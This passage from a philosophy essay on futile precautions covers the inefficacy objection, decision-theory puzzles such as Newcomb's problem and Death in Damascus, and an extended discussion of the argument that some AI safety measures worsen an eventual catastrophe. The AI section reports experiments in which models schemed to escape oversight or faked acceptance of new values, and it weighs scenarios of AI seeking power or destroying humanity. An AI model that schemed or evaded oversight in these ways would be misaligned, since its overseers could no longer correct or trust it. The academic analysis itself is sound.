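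Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this kind of reply. According to Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, he argues that even if your drive takes the world's emissions over a dangerous threshold, other people are always driving too, so the world would have crossed it an imperceptible moment later without you. Kagan's butcher counts his sales when he closes for the day, but emissions keep rising, so there is no final total for your trip to change. Nefsky answers that emissions may one day peak, and that if the peak fell exactly on a threshold, every trip would have made a difference. She thinks this very unlikely, so she allows only an extremely small chance that one drive does any harm.

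Nefsky adds her own objection. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road on Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and very occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, they have the same expected utility. If the expected harm is too small to make Lavish's drive wrong, then on this approach she may carry on as she is, and if it is large enough, Green's rare outing is wrong too. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

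This counts against using expected utility as a complete account of what people are obliged to do, since Green seems to have done her share already. But it doesn't show that her trip is less harmful than Lavish's. Someone who only wants to know whether a precaution is worth the trouble should probably judge the two drives the same.

The deeper disagreement is about acts that have no chance of making a difference. Kagan thinks the effects of such acts give nobody a reason for or against them. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton because she wants Clinton to win. The woman doesn't think her vote will change the result, but she sees it as real progress towards a victory, and Nefsky thinks she is getting something right. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, explains that Nefsky rejects the assumption that if an act makes no difference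 to an outcome, any contribution it makes is superfluous. He objects that her account gives bad results in some cases, so that we may never have a reason to help in her sense. He adds that if we sometimes have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies.

Nefsky's view is most appealing when the group succeeds. If the villagers fill 700 bags and the wall holds, each of them seems to have helped hold back the river, though the wall would still have held if any one of them had stayed home. It is harder to see how anyone could help hold up a wall that was certain to collapse.

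### When the chance of success is zero

If a precaution cannot lower the probability or the size of the harm, the break-even rule gives no reason to take it. But people often say a precaution has zero chance of working when they mean that they can't see how it would work. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a precaution is useless, and thinks that otherwise it would work half the time, gives it a 2.5 per cent chance of working. On Bledin's utilities, that chance is enough to justify the precaution if the harm is more than 20 per cent likely. The woman who has seen water up to the ceiling of the cellar is certain that going there is useless, so she would need a different kind of reason to go.

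Duty might give someone a reason to act even when she is certain to fail. Nefsky notes that when you press a voter on the fact that her vote won't change the result, she is likely to say that voting is her duty as a citizen or expresses her support. Similarly, a lifeguard who is certain she can't reach a drowning man may feel she owes it to him to swim out anyway. A duty to save him gives her no reason to make a swim that can't save him. A duty to try would give her one, though few people would think it required her to drown as well. But if she swims only because she has a duty to try, she isn't taking a precaution, because she isn't swimming to prevent the harm.

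Setting an example is different because it works through its effects. A man who always wears his seat belt, even though it is broken, may teach his children to wear theirs. He might thereby prevent an injury to one of them, so the chance of preventing harm is not zero, and the rule applies to that chance in the usual way. Nefsky doubts that such effects amount to much in the case of the climate. She quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who calls it "fanciful" to think that simply using less energy sends an effective political signal. But she allows that a visitor who sees eco-friendly products in your house might switch to similar ones.

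Information can also justify a precaution that is bound to fail. Suppose a town's engineers are certain that the next flood will overwhelm its old pump. They may run it anyway to find out whether the motor or the pipe fails first. If the test has a one in ten chance of leading them to buy a better pump that would save £100,000 in a later flood, it is worth £10,000. It is worth nothing if they already know how the pump will fail, or if the flood will destroy the town.

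## The view that some safety measures make the eventual failure worse

A shelter that collapses usually leaves you no worse off than if you had stayed at home. The rule for judging precautions that will probably fail relied on this, since it assumed that the harm would be equally large with or without the precaution. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that some measures meant to make artificial intelligence safe will eventually fail, and that the failure will be worse than if nobody had taken them.

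### The doomed climber

You are watching a woman start a climb that you are certain she can't finish. Four feet up, she asks you for some chalk. The chalk won't stop her falling, but it will let her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up might kill her, so you shouldn't give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has the same form and needs three assumptions:

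1. An AI system will eventually fail, whatever safety measures people take.
2. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the more harm it will do.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before the first failure.

Cappelen and colleagues don't think we need to be certain of the second and third assumptions. There may be pillows and spikes at the foot of the cliff, so that a high fall sometimes does less damage than a low one. Their argument needs only higher falls to be worse on average and chalk to raise the average height of a fall. But they still assume there will be a failure, which they define for AI as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

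People who hold this view do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because sterilising a scalpel does not make it more dangerous and locking a door does not make burglars more powerful. In AI, the third assumption has some support. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more reliable and may also make them more willing to release a powerful one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety work can bring the dangers of AI closer. For example, making a model more truthful can also make it more capable. Developers may also take more risks when they feel safer, as a sailor with a life jacket may go out in worse weather. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* adds that competition often strengthens this effect.

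Like the fatalist, someone who refuses the chalk assumes that a harm is going to happen. But the fatalist concludes that the shelter makes no difference, while the chalk does make a difference because it changes the height of the fall. The argument also describes the choice correctly, since the climber falls with or without the chalk and we only have to compare a low fall with a high one. The conclusion follows from the three assumptions, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute at least one of those factual claims about AI.

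### How likely success would have to be

An invented example shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, an AI system will soon fail and kill 10,000 people, and everyone will then give up building such systems. With the measure, there is a probability s that no system ever fails. Otherwise a more powerful system fails later and kills a million people. Counting each death as −1:

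EU(no measure) = −10,000

EU(measure) = −(1 − s) × 1,000,000

The measure is better only if s is above 99 per cent. More generally, if the early failure does harm h and the later one does harm H, the measure is better when

s > 1 − h/H

If the later failure is only twice as bad as the early one, a measure with more than a 50 per cent chance of working is enough. If the later failure kills 8 billion people, the measure must have more than a 99.999875 per cent chance of working.

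For the same reason, a small chance of success may not be enough to justify the measure. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that any chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth taking, and compare taking it to aiming at a shrinking bullseye surrounded by hazards. A small chance is attractive when failure leaves you no worse off than not trying, but in this example failure means 990,000 more deaths.

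The example also assumes that the early failure ends the climb. A climber with a broken leg is not going any higher, but AI companies might carry on after a disaster. Let r be the probability that the early failure leads to a permanent stop, and suppose that if it doesn't, the million people die later as well. The measure is then better when

s > r − h/H

If r is 10 per cent, a success rate above 9 per cent is enough to justify the measure. This assumes that nobody adopts the measure after the early failure. If developers would adopt it then, with the same chance of success, leaving it out at first does less damage, and the threshold rises to 90 per cent. If r is below 1 per cent, the measure is worth taking under either assumption, however unlikely it is to succeed.

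### Whether failure is inevitable

Cappelen and colleagues use "Optimism" for the reply that failure is avoidable. An Optimist has to claim that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Claiming only that safety measures will make disasters rarer isn't enough, because the longer it takes for the next disaster to happen, the more powerful the system will be when it does.

They see three obstacles to this. The first, Bottlenecking, is that every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a power switch, which limits how reliable the measure can be. The second, the Perfection Barrier, is that prevention gets harder and harder to improve as it approaches perfection, much as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Doing damage doesn't require that precision.

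An Optimist might hope to use powerful AI to make AI safe. The third obstacle to this hope, Equilibrium Fluctuation, is that even if the power to protect and the power to harm are balanced on average, the power to harm will sometimes be greater. Cappelen and colleagues imagine Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually win, but a single lapse is enough for disaster, and the disaster will be worse if the lapse comes later.

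A steady risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives about a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of ever failing is only about 18 per cent. So failure isn't inevitable just because the risk never reaches zero. The obstacles give reason to doubt that the risk will fall fast enough, but they don't show that it can't.

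Two of the same philosophers give a less certain picture in a paper with Simon Goldstein. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
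- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A pessimist who gives each a 10 per cent chance of working gets a 65.61 per cent chance of destruction. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent.

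Even the pessimist therefore thinks humanity has about a one in three chance of surviving. This doesn't contradict the climber argument, since humanity could survive several failures that each killed 10,000 people. Giving up certainty doesn't defeat the argument either. Even if we generously treat survival as permanent success, the middle estimate gives a success rate of 93.75 per cent, short of the 99 per cent needed in the first version of the example. An Optimist who thinks failure would be that much worse later must be very confident of success, unless she also doubts that an early failure would stop development.

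Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, thinks the paper gives too little reason to expect powerful systems to destroy us. The paper argues that AI workers will come into conflict with humans because companies will build them to serve some people's interests against others'. Svarc replies that nation-states also favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but this isn't enough to show that they will destroy humanity. The paper also argues that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Svarc answers that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more.

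Svarc also finds the evidence thin. One of the papers they cite describes systems that learned the wrong goal, but many of its examples were designed to show this, and the paper warns that little can be inferred from them about how often it happens in practice.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) say that they never meant to prove that powerful AI will have dangerous goals, only to show that it is less likely to be safe. They point out that states deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, but people and superintelligent machines may not be. They also cite newer experiments in which AI models schemed to escape oversight or pretended to have accepted new values. In answer to another critic, Leonard Dung, they agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because there may be ways of surviving that they haven't thought of.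 None of this supports the certainty that the climber argument assumes.

### Softening the fall

Another reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call Mitigation, is that even if the climber will fall, we can put a net underneath her. For AI, this means limiting the damage a failing system can do. They answer that the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. For example, smoothing out the ripples in a pond takes much finer control than throwing the stone that made them, and death can't be undone at all.

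Proponents of this view also worry that mitigation makes the time of failure less predictable, which can increase the expected harm even if the average time stays the same. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure that is certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of harm. If it is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the expected harm is (1 + 81)/2 = 41 units. Mitigation would have to reduce the harm by about 39 per cent to make up for the change in timing.

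But they grant that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. If someone fixes handles to the rock, the climber will get higher, but she can also grab them on the way down. The handles could be a good idea even if she is certain to fall, as long as the higher fall with them injures her less than a lower fall without them. A system that detects an AI's misbehaviour and quickly shuts the AI down might be like this. To apply the argument to a particular safety measure, we therefore need to know both how long it postpones failure and how much it reduces the harm when failure comes.

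### Accidents as warnings

The remaining replies, grouped under the name Holism, concern more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. You should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. Similarly, if AI is going to cause a final catastrophe whatever we do, we might as well prevent smaller disasters before then.

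They answer that we can't be sure the final catastrophe will happen, and that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. They accept that this complicates the calculation. This Holist thinks that r in the earlier formula, the chance that an early failure leads to a permanent stop, is close to zero.

Some other Holists think the benefits of powerful AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, a claim Cappelen and colleagues regard as highly speculative. Others hope that people would learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This reply seems to overlook that someone who learns from one climb may be safer on the next. Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no decisive answer to a Holist who says that only a severe first failure would make people stop climbing for good.

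Conversely, preventing a small disaster may remove the warning that would have prevented a large one. In an example from *AI Survival Stories*, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and a few years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. This example has the same structure as the climber's chalk, but it also explains the reason for r. *AI Survival Stories* considers an accident more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if engineers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, whereas cars remain legal even though they kill over a million people a year.

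Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, doubts that useful warnings will always come. Some dangers build up as institutions come to rely on many connected AI systems. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves before the 2008 financial crisis, but individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules while banks could still borrow from each other. Vredenburgh also objects morally to a regulator who keeps the rules loose in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban, because the regulator would be using the victims merely as a means of helping other people.

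Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to campaign for a ban after an accident, and do not support causing one. This reply defends them better than it defends someone who withholds a safety measure. If a safety measure would save 10,000 people next year, and developers leave it out to prevent a worse disaster later, they are relying on those deaths, or at least accepting them, for the sake of an uncertain benefit.

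### Stopping the climb

Some readers of the climber paper objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly argues for halting development. A halt is a safety measure, but it is more like persuading the climber to come down than giving her chalk. It prevents systems from becoming more powerful, so the third assumption is false for a halt.

Cappelen and colleagues can accept this, since they mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is therefore about measures that allow development to continue, and someone who accepts it has a reason to favour a halt. The objection does show that it is misleading to call theirs an argument against AI safety in general.

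Some measures, such as risk evaluation, are harder to classify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, and risk evaluation tracks how close the most capable systems are to the edge of that range. Developers may learn from an evaluation that they are near the edge and pull back, or they may be reassured by it and keep going. Whether evaluation makes the eventual failure worse therefore depends on what developers do with the results.

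Halting AI development is also difficult. *AI Survival Stories* lists the lack of worldwide agreement that AI is dangerous, the rewards for building it, and the race between developers, in which anyone who stops still faces the risks created by rivals. Vredenburgh raises a problem for the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Each new AI system may add too little risk to reach the principle's threshold, although the series adds a great deal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that each year of development makes AI harder to give up, which should count against continuing now. They also argue that the total risk must cross the threshold at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when.

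### What the delay is worth

A halt that eventually breaks down may only postpone the failure. But the extra years before an AI catastrophe could matter a great deal, unlike the climber's few extra minutes on the rock. Suppose the failure would kill all 8 billion people alive whether it came early or late. Ignoring births and other deaths, a ten-year delay would then give them 80 billion more years of life in total without making the failure worse. *AI Survival Stories* therefore recommends trying to delay the end if humanity is doomed anyway.

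The climber argument has an exception once she is high enough for a fall to be fatal. Climbing higher can't make the fall any worse, and chalk gives her longer to live. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, because a system powerful enough to kill everyone might torture them instead. They also point out that safety measures could bring the failure sooner, because AI that seems safe may attract more money and speed up the development of dangerous systems.

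Delay is also useful if people can use the time to make failure less likely. *Against racing to AGI* observes that if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability for safety research. But slower progress also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models both effects, and whether delay reduces the risk depends on which is larger.

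For example, suppose developers would spend three months at a certain level of capability with a 2 per cent risk of disaster each month, or about 5.9 per cent in all. At half speed, they would spend six months there. If the extra safety research reduces the monthly risk to 0.8 per cent, the total risk falls to about 4.7 per cent, but if it reduces the monthly risk only to 1.5 per cent, the total rises to about 8.7 per cent. Slowing down helps in this example only if it cuts the monthly risk by at least half.

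Safety research can continue during a complete pause in capability research. But as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out, a laboratory that pauses will have more computing power when it reaches each later level of capability, so it may move through those levels faster and lose some of the time it gained.

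## When the outcome or the choice has been foreseen

The onlooker who withholds the chalk has forecast that the climber will fall. He bases this on the cliff, and would make the same forecast with or without the chalk. Other forecasts depend on what people do to protect themselves, and some are forecasts of that decision itself. Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree when there are such forecasts, although they agree about an ordinary air raid. Going to the shelter then makes you less likely to die, and it is also evidence that you will survive, because people who shelter die less often than people who stay at home. Causal decision theorists consider only the protection, whereas evidential decision theorists go by the evidence. Their advice can therefore differ when a precaution protects people but is also a sign that they are more likely to die.

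### When sheltering is bad news

Suppose a district has an even chance of bombs falling close by, and people are more likely to shelter when they do. Bombs fall close for 90 per cent of the people who shelter and 10 per cent of those who stay at home. When bombs fall close, 20 per cent of the people in the shelter die, compared with 40 per cent of those at home. Otherwise nobody dies. The shelter halves the risk of death when bombs fall close, yet 18 per cent of the people who use it die, compared with 4 per cent of those who stay at home.

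Take a woman who knows only these figures and has Bledin's utilities: 100 for living, −100 for dying and −1 for the trip. If she uses the probability of dying given each act, as in Jeffrey's formula, she gets:

EU(shelter) = 0.18 × (−101) + 0.82 × 99 = 63

EU(stay) = 0.04 × (−100) + 0.96 × 100 = 92

A causal decision theorist will tell her that she can't affect where the bombs fall, so she should use the same even chance of close bombs for both acts. Her risk is then 10 per cent in the shelter and 20 per cent at home:

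U(shelter) = 0.10 × (−101) + 0.90 × 99 = 79

U(stay) = 0.20 × (−100) + 0.80 × 100 = 60

Sheltering has the higher value whenever the probability of close bombs is above 2.5 per cent, not only when the chance is even. On the evidential figures, however, staying is better by 29, compared with only 1 in the fatalist's own table. So it isn't enough to tell the fatalist that the chance of being killed varies with the act, because in this district it varies in a way that seems to support him.

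The nearest published case is the smoking lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. Someone who goes by the simplest evidential calculation gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. In the air raid the same reasoning is more dangerous, because she gives up a precaution that might save her life.

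The evidential theorist's best reply is that the woman has left out something she knows. People don't shelter more on dangerous nights by magic. Suppose they do it because they hear loud engines, that nearly everyone who hears them shelters, and that nearly everyone else stays at home. She can hear for herself whether the engines are loud. Once she takes this into account, her own decision gives her no further evidence about the bombs, and the evidential values become:

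| | Loud engines | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 63 | 95 |
| Stay | 28 | 92 |

Sheltering is better by 35 if the engines are loud and by 3 if they are not. The earlier calculation compared sheltering on a loud night with staying at home on a quiet one. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. The idea is that a smoker with the lesion would notice an urge, or tickle, before deciding, and that urge would already be evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, also complained that the smoking lesion problem requires people to be unsure of their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is contrived. They add that if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

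Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that the two kinds of probability are hard to keep apart once a person takes her own action into account. Suppose the woman had not noticed the engines. Before deciding, she puts her chance of dying if she shelters at 10 per cent. When she finds herself in the shelter, she realises that bombs are probably close and raises her estimate to 18 per cent, the same as the evidential probability. A causal theorist will still say she was right to go, because by then she should put the risk of having stayed at 36 per cent, not 4.

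The tickle defence doesn't help in every case. In a problem Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR Blackmail, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor writes to ask for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean she has no termites. She pays even if she understands her own motives perfectly, since the correlation comes from the conditions for sending the letter and not from anything she might notice about herself.

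The payment is a futile precaution because it does nothing about termites. If 1 per cent of houses have them, people who would refuse to pay lose $10,000 on average, while people who would pay lose $10,990. Being willing to pay only affects which people get a letter, not how often they have termites.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, causal decision theorists themselves argue that the outcome is already settled. An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

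| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Leaving box A behind is rather like taking a precaution against finding box B empty, at a cost of $1,000. The causal decision theorist argues that the precaution is unnecessary if the million is there and ineffective if it isn't, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 either way. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, because the expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Di Lavore and Román (2023) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* that, on this theory, the act needs no direct causal connection with the outcome, as long as observing the act changes the outcome's probability. With these sums, taking only box B has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

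Causal decision theorists can accept this argument and still reject the fatalist's, because nothing you do will change what is in the box, whereas going to the shelter may change whether you die. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow suggests testing such cases by imagining how the choice looks to a better-informed friend. A friend who can see into box B will want you to take both boxes, whether B is full or empty. A friend who knows which bomb is coming will want you to shelter if it is a small one that you would survive only in the shelter. Gallow thinks people are tempted to take one box in cases like Newcomb's because they can control what it is reasonable for them to believe about the money, and mistake this for control over the money.

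The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one box nearly always end up rich and people who take both do not. The causal decision theorist James Joyce answers that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only which boxes people take, not how they reason. They also cite an argument that a causal decision theorist would gladly commit to taking only box B before the predictor makes her prediction, because this would cause the predictor to fill it. The same theorist would see no benefit in committing not to smoke, because that would do nothing about the lesion. This seems to show that the two problems differ in an important way, though a causal theorist can say the difference matters only until the predictor has made her prediction.

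Evidential theorists also face a difficulty with the tickle defence. If knowing her own reasons means that an agent's smoking gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion, it may also mean that her choice of boxes gives her no evidence about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence can yield a version of evidential decision theory that recommends smoking but also recommends taking both boxes.

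Their own theory, functional decision theory, recommends smoking and taking only one box. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, which may run in more than one place. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has in effect run the agent's decision procedure in advance, so the agent should choose as if she were settling both her own act and the prediction. All three theories use the same formula for expected utility but put a different probability into it:

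- Evidential decision theory uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act.
- Causal decision theory uses P(s | do(a)), where only the effects of the act can change.
- Functional decision theory uses P(s | do(D = a)), where D is the output of the agent's decision procedure.

A functional decision theorist takes one box because the prediction depends on D. The lesion and the bombs don't depend on D, so she smokes, and she goes to the shelter in the district where sheltering is bad news.

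The weak point is calculating the probability. The agent has to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an answer it does not give, which is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this, which they call the theory's main drawback, and in their examples they stipulate what depends on the procedure. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a method based on a kind of causation between logical facts, but leaves some of the choices open.

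Some philosophers are satisfied with neither causal nor evidential decision theory. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory but that examples by Arif Ahmed support the evidential theory. He proposes comparing options while holding fixed the facts that your decision does not causally affect.

### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that they were always going to meet there. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the story well known among decision theorists in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, surviving is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death, whose predictions are perfect, waits in whichever city he has predicted the man will be in.

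| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

The man knows that fleeing will fail, though it would be an excellent precaution if Death had decided where to go without considering him. An evidential decision theorist stays, because staying means getting $0 and fleeing means losing $1,000. The theorist would still stay if Death were right only 70 per cent of the time in each city, since the man's chance of surviving would be 30 per cent either way. A functional decision theorist also stays, because Death's prediction depends on the man's decision procedure.

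Causal decision theory gives no stable advice. If *d* is the probability that Death is in Damascus, then:

U(stay) = (1 − d) × 1,000,000

U(flee) = d × 1,000,000 − 1,000

Since Death is always right, *d* is also the probability that the man will stay. If he expects to stay, he should flee, and if he expects to flee, he should stay. The two values are equal when *d* is 50.05 per cent. Joyce recommends that he deliberate until he reaches this point, and then he may do either.

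Yudkowsky and Soares think this leads to absurd results. Suppose someone offers the man, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If he lets the coin choose his city, he has a 50 per cent chance of living. But at Joyce's balance point, causal decision theory values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each and using the coin at $499,499, so under the theory he should refuse the coin. He would give up his only real chance of survival to save $1, because he calculates as if he already had a 50 per cent chance without the coin.

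Causal theorists answer that the man has some control over his death. If he dies in Aleppo, he would have lived had he stayed in Damascus, because Death was not there. Gallow calls it a "fatalistic illusion" to think the choice doesn't matter. The man can't change his belief that he is going to die, and he mistakes this for being unable to change whether he dies. A friend who knew where Death was waiting would think the other city far better.

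But the friend's knowledge wouldn't help the man. If she told him to go to Aleppo and he went, a Death who predicts perfectly would have foreseen the advice and gone there too. The causal theorist is probably right about what would have happened in the other city, but the man can't act on that. For someone deciding whether to spend $1,000 on a camel, evidential and functional decision theory seem to give better advice.

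That doesn't make the fatalist right about other precautions, such as sheltering from a bomb, because where a bomb falls doesn't depend on which building you choose. The man has very unusual evidence that fleeing will fail, since Death has predicted his choice and will act on the prediction.

### Precautions that attract a threat

A danger can also arise because someone predicts the precaution against it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer has a secret whose publication would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

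Once the letter has arrived, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. For the same reason, the driver would pay the man who offered to "look after" her car. A functional decision theorist refuses, because a procedure that refuses attracts less blackmail. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse, they lose $1,000,000 × *e* on average, while people who would pay always lose $1,000. Refusing is therefore the better policy if *e* is below 1 in 1,000.

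However, someone who follows this policy must refuse even when the blackmailer has made a mistake and the program is already running, and so lose a million dollars to save a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say it is good to be the kind of agent who refuses, even though refusing will, on rare occasions, lose a great deal of money. Causal and evidential theorists agree, and would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse, but they deny that refusing is therefore rational once the letter has arrived.

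### What an oracle's report changes

Death predicts the man's choice from its causes. An oracle in Gallow's sense has foreknowledge, meaning that the future event itself causes her to believe in it, much as a fire causes a witness to believe in it. David Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow thinks causal decision theory can handle them if we are careful about what to hold fixed when asking what an act would lead to. He adds two requirements.

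One of Gallow's requirements, Causal Independence, is that any fact your choice doesn't causally affect stays the same when you imagine choosing differently. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. A causal decision theorist who uses only the coin's objective chances would still value the bet at $25 and tell you to buy it, which is terrible advice. Under Causal Independence, the coin will land tails whether or not you bet, so the bet is worth −$50.

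The other requirement, Strong Centering, applies to facts that your choice may affect. It requires that, if you do perform an act, what would happen if you performed it is what does happen. Gallow applies it to a pauper who is going into battle tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of surviving is 90 per cent with armour and 10 per cent without. Surviving with his savings has a utility of 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0. Based on the chances alone, buying the armour has an expected utility of 9 and going without has an expected utility of 2.

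The oracle tells him that he will survive. If *c* is the probability that he will buy the armour, Gallow's version gives:

U(buy) = 9 + c

U(go without) = 11 − 9c

If he is going to buy the armour, he survives in it and would very probably have died without it. If he is not going to buy it, he survives anyway and the armour would have been a waste. Buying is therefore better if *c* is above 20 per cent.

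Gallow does not work through the case in which the oracle says that the pauper will die, but the same method gives:

U(buy) = 9 − 9c

U(go without) = 1 + c

Now buying is better if *c* is below 80 per cent. If the pauper isn't going to buy armour, he will die for lack of it, and it would have given him a 90 per cent chance of living. If he is going to buy it, it will fail, and he would have done better to keep his savings and take the 10 per cent chance. So even a reliable report that he will die doesn't show that the armour is useless, because he may die only for lack of it.

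An evidential decision theorist who is certain that the oracle is right disagrees. If the pauper will survive, he gets 10 with the armour and 11 without it, and if he will die, he gets 0 with it and 1 without it. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Oracle reports survival | Oracle reports death |
|---|---|---|
| Chances alone | Buy | Buy |
| Gallow's version | Buy if *c* is above 20% | Buy if *c* is below 80% |
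| Evidential, oracle certain | Go without | Go without |

The evidential theorist's figures have the same pattern as the fatalist's table, but the fatalist only supposes an outcome, while the pauper has foreseen one. Stalnaker allowed that precautions might well be pointless for someone with good reason to accept that he will be killed. Gallow answers that knowing you will die is different from knowing you will die whatever you do.

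The evidential verdict holds only if the oracle is extremely reliable. Suppose her reports are correct 90 per cent of the time, both when the pauper will live and when he will die, and she says that he will die. His chance of dying is then about 99 per cent without the armour but only 50 per cent with it. The evidential value of buying is 5 and that of going without is about 1.1, so he should buy. With these utilities, the oracle must be right nearly 99 per cent of the time before the evidential theorist tells him not to buy.

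Gallow's advice, however, varies with what the pauper expects to do. Gallow regards this as a fault in causal decision theory and has elsewhere explored ways to correct it. He defends only the theory's account of what each act would achieve. That account explains why the armour may be worth having despite the oracle's report, but it doesn't settle whether the pauper should buy the armour.

Some reports are mainly evidence about what a person will choose. In an example from the philosopher Reuben Stern, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke. Gallow adds the assumption that you are confident only smoking blackens lungs. The report is then evidence that you will smoke, and if you find yourself refusing cigarettes, you should begin to doubt the report. In the same way, if a woman has access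 to a shelter that almost never fails, an oracle's report that she will die in the raid is mostly evidence that she won't go there, and it gives her no reason to stay at home.

Under Stern's theory, people should hold foreknowledge fixed whichever act they are considering. Gallow objects that this can make obviously bad choices seem harmless. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold this fixed while imagining that you take the $1, you will be $100 richer in that case too, so Stern's theory permits you to take the $1.

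### Copies of one program

A predictor who is right 99 times in 100 is hard to find, but anyone can copy a program. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which an agent and her psychological twin choose separately whether to cooperate. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. Her twin defects for the same reason, so each gets $1,000. Evidential and functional decision theorists cooperate with their twins and get $1,000,000 each.

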